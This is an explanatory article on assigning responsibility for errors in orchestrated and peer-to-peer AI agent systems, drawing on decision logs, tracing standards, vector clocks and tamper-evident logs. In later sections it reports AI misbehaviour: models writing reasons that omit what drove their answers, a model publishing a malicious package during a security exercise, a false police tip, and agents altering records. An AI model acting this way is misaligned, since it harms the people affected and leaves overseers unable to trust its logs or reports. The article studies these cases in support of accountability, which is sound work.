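# Attributing responsibility for errors in orchestrated and peer-to-peer agent systems

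## The two structures and what it means to be responsible

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI programs share one task. For example, one program searches, another checks what the first found, and a third acts on the result. When the task goes wrong and someone loses money or comes to harm, the people affected want to know which program was at fault and who must compensate them. Both are hard to establish, partly because mistakes spread through the system. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can pass through many rounds of work, until the final failure gives little hint of where it began.

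### Agents, handoffs and traces

An agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The word has no settled meaning. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes programs in which the model does not control the course of the work. A component that reads an invoice once and returns "genuine" or "forged" is therefore an agent under Weber's definition but not under OpenAI's. It can cause a wrong payment either way, so an investigation that covers only what a vendor calls agents may miss the component that caused the error.

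A language model by itself produces only text. To search a database or send money, it writes a request, and the surrounding software, which holds the passwords and connections, carries it out. Even a simple action therefore has two parts, the request and its execution, and a record may include only one of them.

A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task or result to another. OpenAI uses the word more narrowly, for a one-way transfer in which the receiving agent takes over the work along with the conversation so far. In its example, a triage agent receives a customer's question about a delivery and passes the customer to an order agent, which replies directly. OpenAI's developer page *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a second pattern, in which a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and keeps ownership of the reply. The page describes the first design choice as deciding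 which agent owns the final answer.

The trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. It gives the agent, input and output of each step, though systems often do not record all of these.

### One agent in charge, or none

In an orchestrated system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to subagents and decides what to do with the results they report back. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, for example, an Orchestrator directs agents named WebSurfer, FileSurfer and Coder (*DiLLS*, 2026). *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares this layout to a hub with spokes and notes that the subagents generally do not see the whole task. This matters for blame because a subagent that returns a wrong figure may have had no information about what the figure was for. If the orchestrator splits the task badly, every agent below it works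 on a bad assignment.

In a peer-to-peer system no agent is in charge. The agents divide the work and settle outcomes by exchanging messages. Weber lists shared blackboards, votes and auctions as mechanisms for doing this. In DMAS, a system for robots, each robot has its own language-model agent, and the agents plan by taking turns in a conversation.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two structures by their channels. A centralized system has one channel between the orchestrator and each subagent, so *n* subagents need *n* channels. A decentralized system has a channel between every pair of agents, so *n* agents need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels. Ten peers therefore need 45 channels, compared with ten for an orchestrator with ten subagents. In practice, peers may leave most of their channels unused, but an investigator cannot know in advance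 which ones.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (steering the work). In an orchestrated system the two are separate, because the orchestrator steers by assigning and monitoring work while the subagents send in findings. Among peers, the same message can do both. For example, "I found nothing wrong with this invoice" is both a finding and a push toward paying. The question "who decided?" is therefore easier to ask of an orchestrated system than of a group of peers.

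An orchestrator can also catch other agents' errors. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations of models, structures and tasks, and estimated from the traces that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs, and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. The agents in the first group never exchanged messages, so these figures don't compare orchestrators with peers. The effect on final results was also much smaller, with the multi-agent systems failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

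Orchestrated systems seem to be more common. Weber found that designs with a central agent were the most frequent among the published case studies of one software platform in 2025, though this is a limited sample. Weber also found that the coding agents of four major providers all delegate work to subagents.

### Mixtures

Many systems fit neither description. In a pipeline, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. No agent commands the others, and the agents do not negotiate, because a developer has usually fixed the order beforehand. Qi and colleagues say that a pipeline's outputs are easy to trace, but warn that early mistakes can carry through to the final output.

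Designers also stack agents in layers. AgentOrchestra, one of the systems in the same survey, has a planning layer that splits the task, a middle layer that manages tools and specialist agents, and an execution layer that carries out the operations. An agent in the middle of such a stack can be a subagent to the layer above and an orchestrator to the layer below, so "the orchestrator approved it" may refer to more than one agent.

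A third mixture relies on a shared pool of messages that every agent can read and add to. MetaGPT uses one to imitate a software company, with agents acting as product managers, architects and engineers. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the shared pool as a structure of its own, while Qi and colleagues call MetaGPT a hybrid because centrally written operating procedures constrain what the agents do. Both descriptions are fair, and an investigator would want to check the pool for what each agent could have read and the procedures for what each agent had to do.

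Some teams have a lead, but their members also talk to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature of this kind in the company's coding agent. The lead creates tasks and combines results, but teammates can message one another directly, and one that finishes early can claim the next free task from a shared list. The user can also message any teammate without going through the lead. When a teammate has to plan before acting, it sends the lead a request for approval, and the software grants the request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. Approval from the lead's session therefore doesn't show that the lead judged the plan.

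An investigator can therefore learn little about responsibility from whether the whole system is labelled orchestrated or peer-to-peer. They need to know the structure at the point where the decision was made, because a subagent under an orchestrator may itself be a group of peers that votes.

### A forged invoice

An invented case helps to compare the two pure structures. A company uses agents to handle its suppliers' invoices. A forged invoice arrives, and the company pays 40,000 euros to a fraudulent account.

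In the orchestrated version, a lookup agent and a checking agent both miss the forgery and report no problems to an orchestrator, which approves the payment. The orchestrator could have refused despite the clean reports, and it would have refused if either agent had warned it.

In the peer version, a lookup agent, a checking agent and a payment agent vote in that order, and two yes votes release the payment. All three vote yes, so the checking agent's vote releases the payment before the payment agent votes.

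The forger is to blame in both versions, and is probably out of reach. The remaining dispute is about the company's own system. The fact, given above, that the orchestrator "would have refused" would be hard to establish in a real case, because it concerns a run that never took place and no ordinary record of the actual run contains it. Assuming it here separates the arguments about responsibility from the difficulty of establishing the facts.

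### Three questions in one word

"Who was responsible for the loss?" combines three questions: which component caused the payment, which component fell short of its assigned role, and which person or company must answer for the loss.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines line by line in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, meaning that it was his role to protect them. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. The courts then found him responsible, meaning liable. The captain always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. He may have been wrong about the cause, but he used the word correctly, since a storm can cause a loss without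 being liable for it. Hart also used the word for the mental capacity a person needs in order to be answerable at all.

Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, complains that earlier writers slid between these senses, sometimes within their own arguments, and that improbable claims were accepted as a result. He thinks many philosophers still confuse them.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI and clarifies what can count as an answer to each question. Almost anything can be a cause, including an agent, a person or a wrong entry in the supplier database, and it need not be the only cause or the most important one. An AI system can also have a role, but only one made up of tasks, with no legal or moral duties. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable or morally responsible, because no legal system treats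 AI systems as persons and because such systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Philosophers could dispute the second reason, but the first is enough to make the answer to the legal part of the third question a person or a company, whatever the answers to the other two.

That third question is both moral and legal. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarized in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), distinguishes the two. A company can settle a legal claim without resolving the moral complaint against it.

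The orchestrator's approval in the invoice case was a cause of the payment, because no money would have moved without it. Whether the orchestrator also fell short of its role depends on its instructions, which don't change the causal finding. If it was instructed only to weigh its two subagents' reports, it arguably did its job, because it weighed them and both were clean. If it was also instructed to inspect the invoice, it failed.

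The payment agent in the peer version shows the reverse. If its task included examining the invoice before voting, it did that task badly. But the second yes had already released the money, so a no from the payment agent would have come too late. An engineer who repaired the payment agent would be fixing a real fault, but that fault didn't cause the company's 40,000 euro loss.

Sometimes the role itself is defective. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical AI, mentions duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. If the lookup agent was told only to fetch the supplier's record, and the checking agent only to verify the arithmetic, both did what they were told even though they missed the forgery. The inquiry then has to move on to whoever wrote their instructions.

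Finding the cause and the failed role still does not identify who must answer for the harm. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm and having a legal duty as necessary for liability but not sufficient. *What's my role?*, however, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The two claims are compatible if the party who causes the harm need not be the one held liable. In the standard case, an employee wrongfully causes harm and the law holds the employer liable.

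Liability can also fall on the wrong person. Porter and colleagues discuss "liability sinks", people who absorb the liability for a system's failure because they were nearest to it. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver had been negligent, but only she was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. A clerk whose name is on the payment run could end up in a similar position. The opposite problem arises higher up in the company, where so many people contributed that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. This is called the problem of many hands.

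Accountability is the duty of a person or organization to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. A software vendor that refunds the 40,000 euros but cannot explain how the invoice got through has met only the second part of this duty. For Gardner, the basic form of responsibility is the ability to give an account of oneself, by justification or excuse, and a preoccupation with blame hides this.

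### The order of an investigation

Porter and colleagues start from causes and work toward liability, though they allow that an inquiry could start with roles instead. Investigators of agent errors have a practical reason to start with causes, because they rely on records and some of those may not last.

The investigator starts with the records. In an orchestrated system, the main record is the decision log, the part of the trace that contains the orchestrator's plans, assignments, choices and stated reasons, and the investigator has to consider what it leaves out. A peer-to-peer system may have no such log, so someone has to piece together who sent what to whom. The investigator then turns to failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step at which the run went wrong, and tests this finding by rerunning the case from that step with one thing changed. If several steps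 turn out to matter, the investigator has to divide responsibility among them. The result depends heavily on the decision rule, since the same mistakes can leave one agent, several or none responsible under different rules.

The inquiry then moves from components to people, first within the organizations that built and ran the system and then under the law. Two questions that apply beyond the single case are how much of this a company could have settled by assigning responsibility before the system ran, and whether a central decision log makes accountability clearer or only makes it look clearer.

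## What an orchestrator's log records and what it leaves out

When an orchestrated system causes harm, the decision log is the obvious place to start, because it covers the whole task and is much shorter than the full trace. But the orchestrator wrote much of the log and may be at fault.

### Magentic-One's two ledgers

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system whose orchestrator keeps a task ledger for the whole task and a progress ledger for the current step. The researchers tested it on models that are now long out of date, but they described these ledgers in unusual detail, and newer systems keep similar ones.

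Before any subagent acts, the orchestrator fills in the task ledger. It lists facts it already has, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan in ordinary language that names an agent for each step. Because the ledger lists facts and guesses separately, an investigator can sometimes tell when a mistake was made. For example, if the first version lists a supplier's bank account as a guess and a later version lists it as a fact, the steps between them should contain whatever led the orchestrator to make the change.

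The plan is weaker evidence, because Fourney and colleagues treat it as a hint that neither the orchestrator nor the subagents have to follow. A step listed in the plan may never have been carried out, and a departure from the plan isn't in itself a fault.

Before each step, the orchestrator records its answers to five questions in the progress ledger: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what to ask of that agent. The last two answers are the assignment, and an investigator can read them alongside the subagent's reply to see which agent had which job and what it returned. The first three are the orchestrator's judgments at that moment. If the orchestrator wrote that the team was making progress just after a subagent returned an error message, the investigator has evidence about the orchestrator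 as well as the subagent.

The orchestrator also counts the steps on which the team is stuck. In the 2024 experiments, once the count passed two, the orchestrator had to stop, identify what might have gone wrong, and revise the ledger and the plan. The log of a run that got stuck may therefore already contain a diagnosis, which is a useful lead even though the orchestrator that wrote it may have caused the problem.

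Fourney and colleagues built the ledgers to help the system finish its tasks. When they replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next speaker, with no ledgers, plans or explicit instructions, performance on GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, dropped by 31%. The ledgers contain what the orchestrator needed to continue, so they may leave out information an investigator needs.

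Newer systems have adapted the idea. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator still writes a progress ledger, but it agrees the plan with the user and needs the user's approval for any new plan. Its records can therefore show that a person accepted a plan, which matters when the inquiry considers people's responsibility. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research that reduces the task ledger to four fields: an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Software checks that every pending task has an owner. The paper presents this as a way of making accountability auditable. The ledger shows who had each task, but not whether the owner did it well. If the checking agent missed the forgery, the entry for "check the invoice" could still be complete, with that agent as owner and "done" as status.

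### Traces in a common format

A ledger belongs to one system, so companies that run agents from several suppliers need records in a shared format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is developing one for generative AI. The format's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and usually a link to the operation that triggered it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A companion page, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers a single call to a model.

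Spans are good evidence of order and timing. An investigator can see that the orchestrator invoked the checking agent at 09:02:33, that the checking agent used one tool, and that the orchestrator called the payment tool 37 seconds later. The software around the model writes these entries, so they don't depend on what the orchestrator reports about its own actions.

An orchestrator's log can show the exact time of every handoff without showing what one agent told another, because recording prompts and responses is optional, according to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor. The identifying fields also vary. Honeycomb, another vendor, requires an agent name and a conversation identifier in its documentation, and advises giving each agent a unique name. Axiom asks for the same two fields only when they are available. If two copies of a checking agent share a name and the spans carry no other identifier,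 an investigator may be unable to tell which copy cleared the invoice.

Honeycomb lists nine kinds of operation, including chatting, retrieving data and executing a tool, but not planning, approving or refusing. An approval would appear as an ordinary model call, or only as the tool call that followed it. Only the text would show that it was an approval, and the company may not have kept that text.

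The standard is also still changing, and OpenTelemetry lists its agent conventions as "Development". According to Greptime (2026), a database company, every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the generative AI conventions, and the span for invoking a workflow arrived only in 1.41. An earlier release stopped recording each message as its own event because long conversations produced too many events to search easily. An investigator looking at an older incident has to find out which version the company was using before concluding from a missing entry that an action didn't happen.

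### The orchestrator's messages as a summary

Full traces are long, and developers want something shorter to read. InconLens, a tool that Yan and colleagues built to compare repeated runs of one task, takes this shorter account from the orchestrator's messages. They reason that an orchestrator keeps track of the whole task, so its messages compactly summarize the system's state, while subagents' records are full of minor detail.

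The tool keeps only the orchestrator's messages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar each message is to the next. Where the similarity falls below a set threshold, the tool starts a new segment, on the assumption that the work has moved to a new stage. A language model describes each segment, and a developer edits, merges or discards the descriptions. The developer can then compare the resulting list of milestones, such as finding an exchange rate, across runs.

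In one case study, a developer examined five failed attempts by Magentic-One to rebalance an investment portfolio. The milestones showed that the runs had failed at different stages. In some, the file agent could not find the files it needed. In others, the web agent kept searching the same sites for prices without success, although the system reported no explicit error. The developer found the explanation only in the web agent's own log, which showed that the sites had blocked the agent with reCAPTCHA challenges.

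The orchestrator's messages were enough to locate the problem but not to explain it. From the summary alone, the web agent seems incompetent, but once the developer had seen the blocked pages, she blamed the orchestrator for failing to recognize that the approach was hopeless and change it in time. Yan and colleagues keep the raw logs available in the tool for this kind of check, as the developers they interviewed had consistently asked.

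### What the log leaves out

The reCAPTCHA challenges were at least in a subagent's log. Other things an investigator needs may not be in any log.

An orchestrator's decision log leaves out the context each subagent had when it acted. The log contains the instruction the orchestrator sent, but a subagent's answer also depends on its standing instructions, the earlier messages it can still read and the results of its tools. Magentic-One makes every agent clear its context whenever the orchestrator revises the plan, so a subagent could read a warning about a supplier and no longer have it five minutes later. Someone who later sees both the warning and the mistake in the full log may judge that subagent too harshly. Investigators are also measurably less accurate at finding the faulty agent when inputs are missing.

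Summaries lose material too. Magentic-One's web agent can answer a question about an entire document and send back only the answer, so the orchestrator doesn't have to direct it through the document screen by screen. The orchestrator may never see the document. If page 30 contained a warning that the answer doesn't mention, the orchestrator's log is the same whether the agent missed the warning, noticed it and left it out, or answered a question unrelated to it.

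Some work happens entirely outside the orchestrator's view. A subagent may call tools or direct subagents of its own, and in Claude Code's agent teams the members can message each other without going through the lead. A subagent can also reach its result by an unexpected method. When Fourney and colleagues removed the two agents that write and run code, the file agent read a program and predicted its output instead, and a predicted number looks the same in a log as a calculated one.

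Options that the orchestrator never considered are the hardest to recover. The progress ledger names the agent that should act next but does not list the alternatives, and even a log that listed them could only include those that had come up. In the portfolio case, the orchestrator got further in the runs where it gave up on browsing and had its agents write a script to fetch the prices. Nothing in the log of a stuck run would suggest that a script was possible. The developer noticed the missed option because she could compare other runs of the same task. Someone investigating a single bad payment will not have other runs to compare at the start.

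### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

Many logs include reasons. An orchestrator might write that it approved a payment because both checks were clean, but this is not proof that it was or wasn't at fault.

The reason an orchestrator logs for a decision is text that the model generated, as it generated the decision, and not a readout of the calculation that produced the decision. A reason written after the decision cannot have caused it. One written before may have influenced it, but so may anything else in the prompt. For example, an orchestrator instructed to clear all invoices by noon could approve a doubtful one because of the deadline and log only that the checks were clean.

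Experimenters can test this by changing what the model sees and checking whether its explanation changes too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are obsolete, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates. But the experiment shows that a model can write plausible reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

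Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. In one case, according to the news site The Decoder, Claude Mythos 5 considered whether to publish a malicious software package. It wrote that doing so would be "NOT okay", then reasoned that it must still be in a simulation, and published the package.

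Anthropic's researchers tested whether the mistaken belief led to the attack, as the transcript suggests, by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. They report that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The belief in a simulation may have made the attack easier to justify, but the model didn't need to hold it as firmly as its original reasoning implied. The test used a single transcript, and the edits may not have removed the belief altogether. Each incident involved one agent working alone, but orchestrators run on the same kinds of model, and nothing about the role makes their stated reasons more reliable.

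A model's stated reasons are better evidence of what it was aware of than of why it acted. The words "NOT okay" show that the objection had come up before Mythos 5 acted. Likewise, if an orchestrator writes that an account number looks unusual and then approves the payment, an investigator can tell that it noticed the number.

An agent may also falsify the record. Case studies by Anthropic's alignment researchers include one agent that altered records and another that mislabelled a transcript. In the four security incidents, by contrast, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. A company can reduce the risk by having separate software write the log where the agents can't edit it.

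### Logs that nobody reads

Even a complete and accurate log helps only once someone reads it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

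Anthropic's test logs contained evidence of the false tip from the start. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company found it 72 days later, on September 28. It told the police on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Both organizations had therefore held a record of the event for more than two months without knowing it. The police called the delay unacceptable.

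The harm was small, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of every case it covers as minimal. The delay would matter more in a case like the forged invoice, where the company might recover the money if it acted within hours.

Much of the difficulty comes from the volume of logs. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company identified only after finding those transcripts in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagents' logs. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and nothing else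 as serious.

Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts by hand, so AI systems will do most of the reading. In 2024, Fourney and colleagues already had a language model turn each Magentic-One log into a report on the root cause, because manual inspection was too slow. Such a report is one model's summary of a log that another model largely wrote, so an investigator should check the original entries before blaming anyone.

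### A log for the forged invoice

The orchestrated version of the invoice case might leave the log below. Suppose the surrounding software added the times and copied the messages, so nobody disputes them.

| Log entry | Proves | Suggests | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 Plan: look up the supplier, check the invoice, pay if both are clean | The orchestrator wrote this plan before either check | It meant to rely on the two reports | Whether it considered phoning the supplier |
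| 09:02:14 To lookup agent: confirm that this supplier is on file | The wording of the assignment | The agent had no instruction to compare account numbers | What its standing instructions required |
| 09:02:31 From lookup agent: supplier on file, no problems | The agent reported no problem | It found the supplier's record | Which account number was on that record |
| 09:02:33 To checking agent: check this invoice | The checking agent had the second task | The orchestrator left the method to the agent | Whether the agent received the invoice or only a summary |
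| 09:03:05 From checking agent: no problems | Both reports were clean | The agent examined something | What it examined |
| 09:03:09 Decision: approve. Reason: both checks clean | The approval came after both reports | The clean reports led to the approval | Whether a warning would have led to a refusal |
| 09:03:10 Payment tool: 40,000 euros sent | The money left one second after the approval | No person reviewed the payment in between | Who at the company allowed payments without review |

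At least two histories fit these entries. In one, the supplier's record contained the genuine account number, which didn't match the invoice, and the lookup agent left the mismatch out of its report. In another, the forger had tricked a clerk a week earlier into changing the supplier's record to match the forged invoice, so the lookup agent had no mismatch to report.

The first history leads the investigator to the lookup agent and the orchestrator's narrow instruction, and the second to the clerk and the company's procedure for changing bank details. The lookup agent's own trace would show which history occurred if it included the record that the agent retrieved. If the company kept only the orchestrator's log, the investigator would have to check the supplier database's history of changes as well as its current contents.

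## Reconstructing what happened between peers

In the peer version of the invoice case, the lookup, checking and payment agents vote in that order, and the second yes releases the 40,000 euros. No agent keeps a log like the orchestrator's, so the investigator has to fit together three partial records, one for each agent.

An orchestrator's approval is one event in one record, whereas the peers' payment took two votes, each in a different agent's record. Each agent may have written down a reason for its own vote, but no agent had the task of explaining the payment. Unless the peers recorded commitments to each other beforehand, the records may not even show which of them had to compare the account numbers. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) describes similar networks, in which each agent observes only part of the system's state and the behaviour of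 the whole often does not result from any single agent's decision.

The invoice case has only three agents and a known voting rule, so an investigator has a reasonable chance of reconstructing what happened. This requires knowing what information each agent had when it voted, which depends on the order of events.

### Ordering events without a shared clock

Merging the agents' records and sorting them by timestamp can put events in the wrong order, because agents on different machines have different clocks. An entry stamped 09:02:20 on one machine may be older than an entry stamped 09:02:18 on another. Even perfect clocks would not be enough to reconstruct what happened, because an agent can't act on a message that is still on its way.

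Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order that needs no clocks. He treats each process as a sequence of events, counts sending and receiving a message as events, and writes *a* → *b* for "*a* happened before *b*". Three rules define the relation:

- If *a* and *b* are events in the same process and *a* comes first, then *a* → *b*.
- If *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, then *a* → *b*.
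- If *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Neither could then have affected the other, however far apart they were in time.

Some pairs of events in a peer-to-peer run have no order. Lamport showed how to put all the events into one list anyway, by numbering them and breaking ties arbitrarily, but different numberings produce different lists. A timeline of the run may therefore show unordered events in an order that its author chose.

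Vector clocks, developed later, distinguish ordered events from concurrent ones. Each agent keeps a row of counts, one for every agent in the system, all starting at zero. It adds one to its own count at each of its own events and attaches the row to every message it sends. When a message arrives, the receiving agent keeps the larger number in each position of the two rows, then adds one to its own count. The row at any event then shows how many events at each agent could have influenced it, including the event itself.

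Suppose that the three agents exchange six messages about the forged invoice and that casting a vote and sending it count as one event. The counts below are in the order lookup, checking, payment.

| Message | Row when sent | Row when received |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup to checking: "Supplier on file, no problems" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 2. Payment to checking: "Has anyone phoned this supplier?" | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 4, 1) |
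| 3. Lookup to checking: "I vote yes" | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| 4. Checking to payment: "I vote yes" | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 3, 2) |
| 5. Checking to payment: "No, nobody has" | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 4) |
| 6. Payment to lookup: "I vote yes" | (2, 3, 3) | (3, 3, 3) |

The row for the checking agent's vote, which released the money, is (2, 3, 0). The zero means nothing the payment agent did could have influenced that vote. The payment agent may have asked its question several seconds before the vote, but the question reached the checking agent only afterward. Both of the lookup agent's messages had arrived before the vote, so either could have influenced it.

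The payment agent's vote has the row (2, 3, 3). The first number is 2 even though the lookup agent never sent the payment agent anything. Any influence the lookup agent had on that vote passed through the checking agent, which had received the lookup agent's report and vote before voting itself.

To order two events, the investigator compares their rows position by position. One event happened before another if none of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller. The checking agent's answer, (2, 5, 1), has a larger second number than the payment agent's vote, (2, 3, 3), but a smaller third number, so neither happened before the other and they are concurrent. The payment agent therefore voted without the answer to its own question, which may count against it, although its vote came too late to stop the payment.

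The same problem can arise in orchestrated systems. In an example from *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), an orchestrator sends a software patch to a testing agent and a security agent, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer learns that the required tests have passed. A later test fails, but the report is still in transit when the committer merges the patch. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge and makes the committer look careless. Bollig's system attaches vector clocks to the messages so that the committer's software can base the decision on the latest results that have reached it. The system is meant for controlling a run, but an investigator could use the same clock data afterwards.

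Happened-before establishes only that one event could have influenced another. The lookup agent's report reached the checking agent in time, but it may have made no difference to the vote. Influence can also travel outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The computers may order the second request before the first because neither has a record of the call. With agents, a clerk might similarly copy text from one agent's window into another's.

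### Shared message pools

A shared pool like MetaGPT's seems to avoid the ordering problem because all the messages are in one place, and the software that manages the pool can number each one as it arrives. *Token Coherence* (2026) uses version numbers of this kind for agents that edit shared documents. These are enough for a single document, but the system may need full vector clocks when a change to one document depends on another.

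Version numbers show the order in which agents posted to a pool, but not when they read it. Suppose the payment agent had posted its question to a pool as item 14 and the checking agent had posted its vote as item 16. The question was available before the vote, but the checking agent may have last read the pool when item 12 was the newest post. For Lamport's second rule to apply, the system has to log each reading as the receipt of a message, along with the version the agent read. Many investigators will find only the list of posts, which can make agents seem better informed than they were.

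### Signed logs and witnesses

All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the records. An operator who fears blame could delete or add a message after the loss. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, address this problem for networks of computers whose operators may not trust each other. They start from a simplified design in which every message passes through a trusted relay, so all the computers receive the same messages in the same order. A shared pool with an honest manager would be close to this design. They call the assumption of a trusted relay unrealistic, and PeerReview works without one.

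Each computer, or node, keeps its own log and has a private key for signing messages. The log is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, and in practice nobody can find a second record that gives the same number. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*ₖ, a type *t*ₖ (such as "send" or "receive") and content *c*ₖ, and its hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

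*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

The double bars join the parts together. Altering entry 14 changes its hash and the hash of every later entry. A node that signs the hash of entry 17 therefore commits to the whole log through entry 17. Hash chains are much older than PeerReview. *NovaFabric* (2026), which seals records of agent runs, traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

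When one node sends a message to another, it logs the message and attaches its signed hash. The receiving node logs the receipt and sends back its own signed hash. Each node then has proof that the other logged the exchange. If the checking agent's operator later deleted the question about phoning the supplier, the payment agent's operator could produce a signed hash that doesn't match the shortened log.

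The chain also shows that the checking agent logged the question after the vote, but the agent's software could have received the question earlier and held it back. In general, PeerReview can't tell a node that ignores a message from one with a slow connection. It marks either kind of node as "suspected" until the node responds, and reserves the stronger verdict, "exposed", for nodes against which it has proof.

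A dishonest node could also keep two logs. Haeberlen and colleagues imagine a server with ten units of storage that grants eight to one client and five to another. Each grant looks proper to the client that receives it, and the server could show each client a log that omits the other's grant. To detect this, PeerReview assigns every node a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that check it. Nodes forward the signed hashes they receive to the sender's witnesses, which request the log entries that connect the hashes. No single chain of entries can contain hashes from both logs, so the server can't supply the entries requested.

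Finally, each witness checks what the node did using a reference program, a copy of the software the node should be running. The witness starts the program from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log and compares its outputs with the recorded ones. The program has to be deterministic, meaning that the same state and inputs always give the same outputs. Any difference then proves that the node departed from the reference program.

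PeerReview's guarantees hold if messages eventually get through and each node, or at least one of its witnesses, works correctly. Every fault that affects a correct node then eventually leads to at least one faulty node being exposed or permanently suspected. No correct node is ever exposed or permanently suspected. This protection against false accusation is valuable in a dispute over blame because an operator can use the log to show that its node did what the program required.

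Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on the hardware of the time. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request to a file server. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third because every server also had to replay the work of two others. Postponing the checks to quiet periods recovered most of the lost throughput during short bursts. In an email system with five witnesses per node, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. They estimated that the email system could grow to about 130 nodes with the full guarantees, or beyond 10,000 with a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault.

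A group of language-model agents is usually much smaller than that, and a model call often takes seconds, so the signatures would add almost no overhead. Replay would add more, since each witness would have to repeat every model call.

### Why replay doesn't settle who was at fault

A more basic problem with replay is that language models' outputs vary. PeerReview can handle ordinary randomness by logging the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of agents, also records a seed and a hash of the model. But *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that an agent's outputs are not reproducible bit for bit on stochastic hardware. If a witness gets a different answer, the operator may have been dishonest, or there may only have been a small numerical difference between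 the two machines.

Even if someone solved that problem and made every rerun exact, a rerun wouldn't show whether the checking agent did its job, because the reference program would be the same model with the same instructions. If the agent missed the forgery, the rerun would miss it too, and the outputs would match. The match would prove only that the operator ran the declared model and didn't alter its reply, which is useful if the operator is under suspicion.

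Haeberlen and colleagues described a version of this problem in ordinary software as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. If a storage network lets its users offer any amount of space, including none, PeerReview can't expose the ones who offer none, because they have broken no rule. The instruction "check this invoice" states a purpose but almost no rules for meeting it. No program defines the correct response to every invoice, and if one did, the company could have used it instead of the agent.

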